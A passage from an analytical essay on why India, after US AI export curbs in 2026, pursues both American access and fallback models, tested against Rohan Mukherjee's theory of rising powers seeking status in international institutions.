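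India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, which a government that mainly resented American denial would have been unlikely to do. *India and the United States*, from the Singapore research institute ISAS, gives a simpler reason for joining: no other partner can offer India as much computing power or scientific research. Membership also helps India address its dependence on China. In June, the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, and Pax Silica's American head discussed critical minerals as well as AI and chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*.

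Krishnan kept asking for American models even after the cut-off. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that he called India "one of the trusted countries" exploring participation in Project Glasswing at a business conference. He added that "we cannot wait for that process", and that his ministry was already testing critical code with other models, which he rated 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. A dependent customer would be expected to build a fallback while still seeking the original.

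Indian companies were similarly practical. Gupta reports that they were considering GLM-5.2 and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models that they could run cheaply on Indian hardware. Shortly before the cut-off, Just Security had judged that India had no desire to turn to Chinese models. Either the order changed some minds, or Just Security had underestimated the appeal of cheap models that nobody could withdraw.

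If Indians objected to technology denial in principle, they should want China to be free to buy advanced American chips. In a 2026 paper on the American debate over selling those chips to China, the Takshashila Institution instead expressed concern about Chinese dominance of AI. The Indian government does not seem to have publicly taken a side.

History can also support the case for working with Washington. Dhruva Jaishankar, who heads the think tank ORF America and is the Indian foreign minister's son, testified before a US House committee in December 2025. Jaishankar (2025) began with the "swift" and severe American sanctions of 1998, but presented them as the start of a converging partnership, under a heading that dated it from 1998 to 2025.

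Indians who want firmer access to AI often ask for India to be placed in a higher tier. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should seek "allied-tier treatment", or at least clear rules for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, who co-founded the company AI&Beyond, wanted eligibility by tier, like the arrangements for countries close to NATO. In 1998 Jaswant Singh had objected to any division of the world into classes. Narendran and Bindra accept such a division and want Washington to put India in a better class. Dependence and rank both explain this position better than resentment does.

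### Rising powers and unequal rules

Rohan Mukherjee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, developed the fullest theory of rank in *Ascending Order* (2022). He assumes that rising powers want wealth and security, but also want the great powers to recognise them as equals. They seek that recognition in the institutions the great powers use to manage the world. How they respond to an institution depends on its openness and procedural fairness, which Mukherjee defines in LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023). Openness is how easily a newcomer can become a leader of the institution, and procedural fairness is whether the institution treats the newcomer without bias compared with the existing great powers.

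| | Fair procedures | Unfair procedures |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to new leaders** | Cooperate | Try to change how the institution makes decisions |
| **Closed to new leaders** | Try to widen the criteria for leadership | Protest, discredit or undermine the institution |

Japan is one of the book's three main cases, along with India and the nineteenth-century United States. In 1919 the great powers rejected Japan's proposal for a clause on racial equality in the League of Nations. Two years later, at the Washington naval conference, the United States offered to scrap far more warship tonnage than Japan would have to. Japan then accepted a treaty that allowed it only three tons of the largest warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. *Rising Powers and the International Order* (Mukherjee and Raghavan, 2022) attributes this cooperation to the fairness of the American offer.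 In 1924 Congress effectively ended Japanese immigration, and Japan came to see the international order as racist and to challenge it.

The theory explains why a government might accept fewer ships, which is hard to explain on purely material grounds. It is less convincing as an explanation of Japan's break with the naval treaty. Japan did not give notice that it would leave until December 1934, ten years after the immigration law. By then the world had been through a depression, and Japan's army had seized Manchuria.

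India's leaders distrusted the closed talks that led to the founding of the IAEA, and proposed geography as a criterion for joining them. The great powers let Homi Bhabha preside over the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy, and in 1962 India joined a UN committee on disarmament. According to this account, India sincerely pursued agreements on testing and non-proliferation in those years, and kept doing so even after China's nuclear test in 1964. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty closed the group of nuclear powers to new members, India began to object to the whole nuclear order.

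But in his essay, Jaswant Singh traced India's interest in a nuclear explosion to Prime Minister Shastri, who died more than two years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Fear of China was therefore probably changing Indian policy before the treaty limited which countries could be recognized as nuclear powers.

Oates (2023), reviewing *Ascending Order*, objects that rising powers may want a just order as well as a high place in it, and cites India's complaint of "nuclear apartheid". India's later conduct supports Mukherjee's view. In 2008 it accepted an exception that left the rule in force for others, and after joining three supplier groups it stopped attacking such groups at the UN. A country that mainly wanted equal treatment for everyone would have been less satisfied with that.

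The theory best explains India's response on AI where there is an institution to join. India cooperated when it could chair the New Delhi summit. The Nuclear Suppliers Group excluded India, which has sought membership since 2016.

American chip controls fit Mukherjee's theory less well. The United States wrote the Diffusion Rule alone and set no criteria for entering the top tier, so the arrangement was both closed and unfair. The theory predicts that India would protest, but New Delhi said that it was evaluating the impact. The theory may not apply to rules that a single country makes under its own law. Dependence also explains the restraint, since India had no other source for the chips and could still buy as many as it needed. Sullivan de Estrada's *India and Security Norms in the Liberal International Order* describes a similar balance in security policy, where India works more closely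 with the United States while resisting hierarchy and binding commitments.

If Mukherjee is right, Washington could win more Indian cooperation by giving India a say in how it allocates access, even without offering more chips. He acknowledges that this has a limit, since a top tier that admits everyone confers little status.

Being treated as an ally would not protect India from losing access to models either, since British users lost Fable 5 too. If Washington treated India as an ally and New Delhi still paid for its own models as a precaution, dependence would be the better of the two explanations for its policy.
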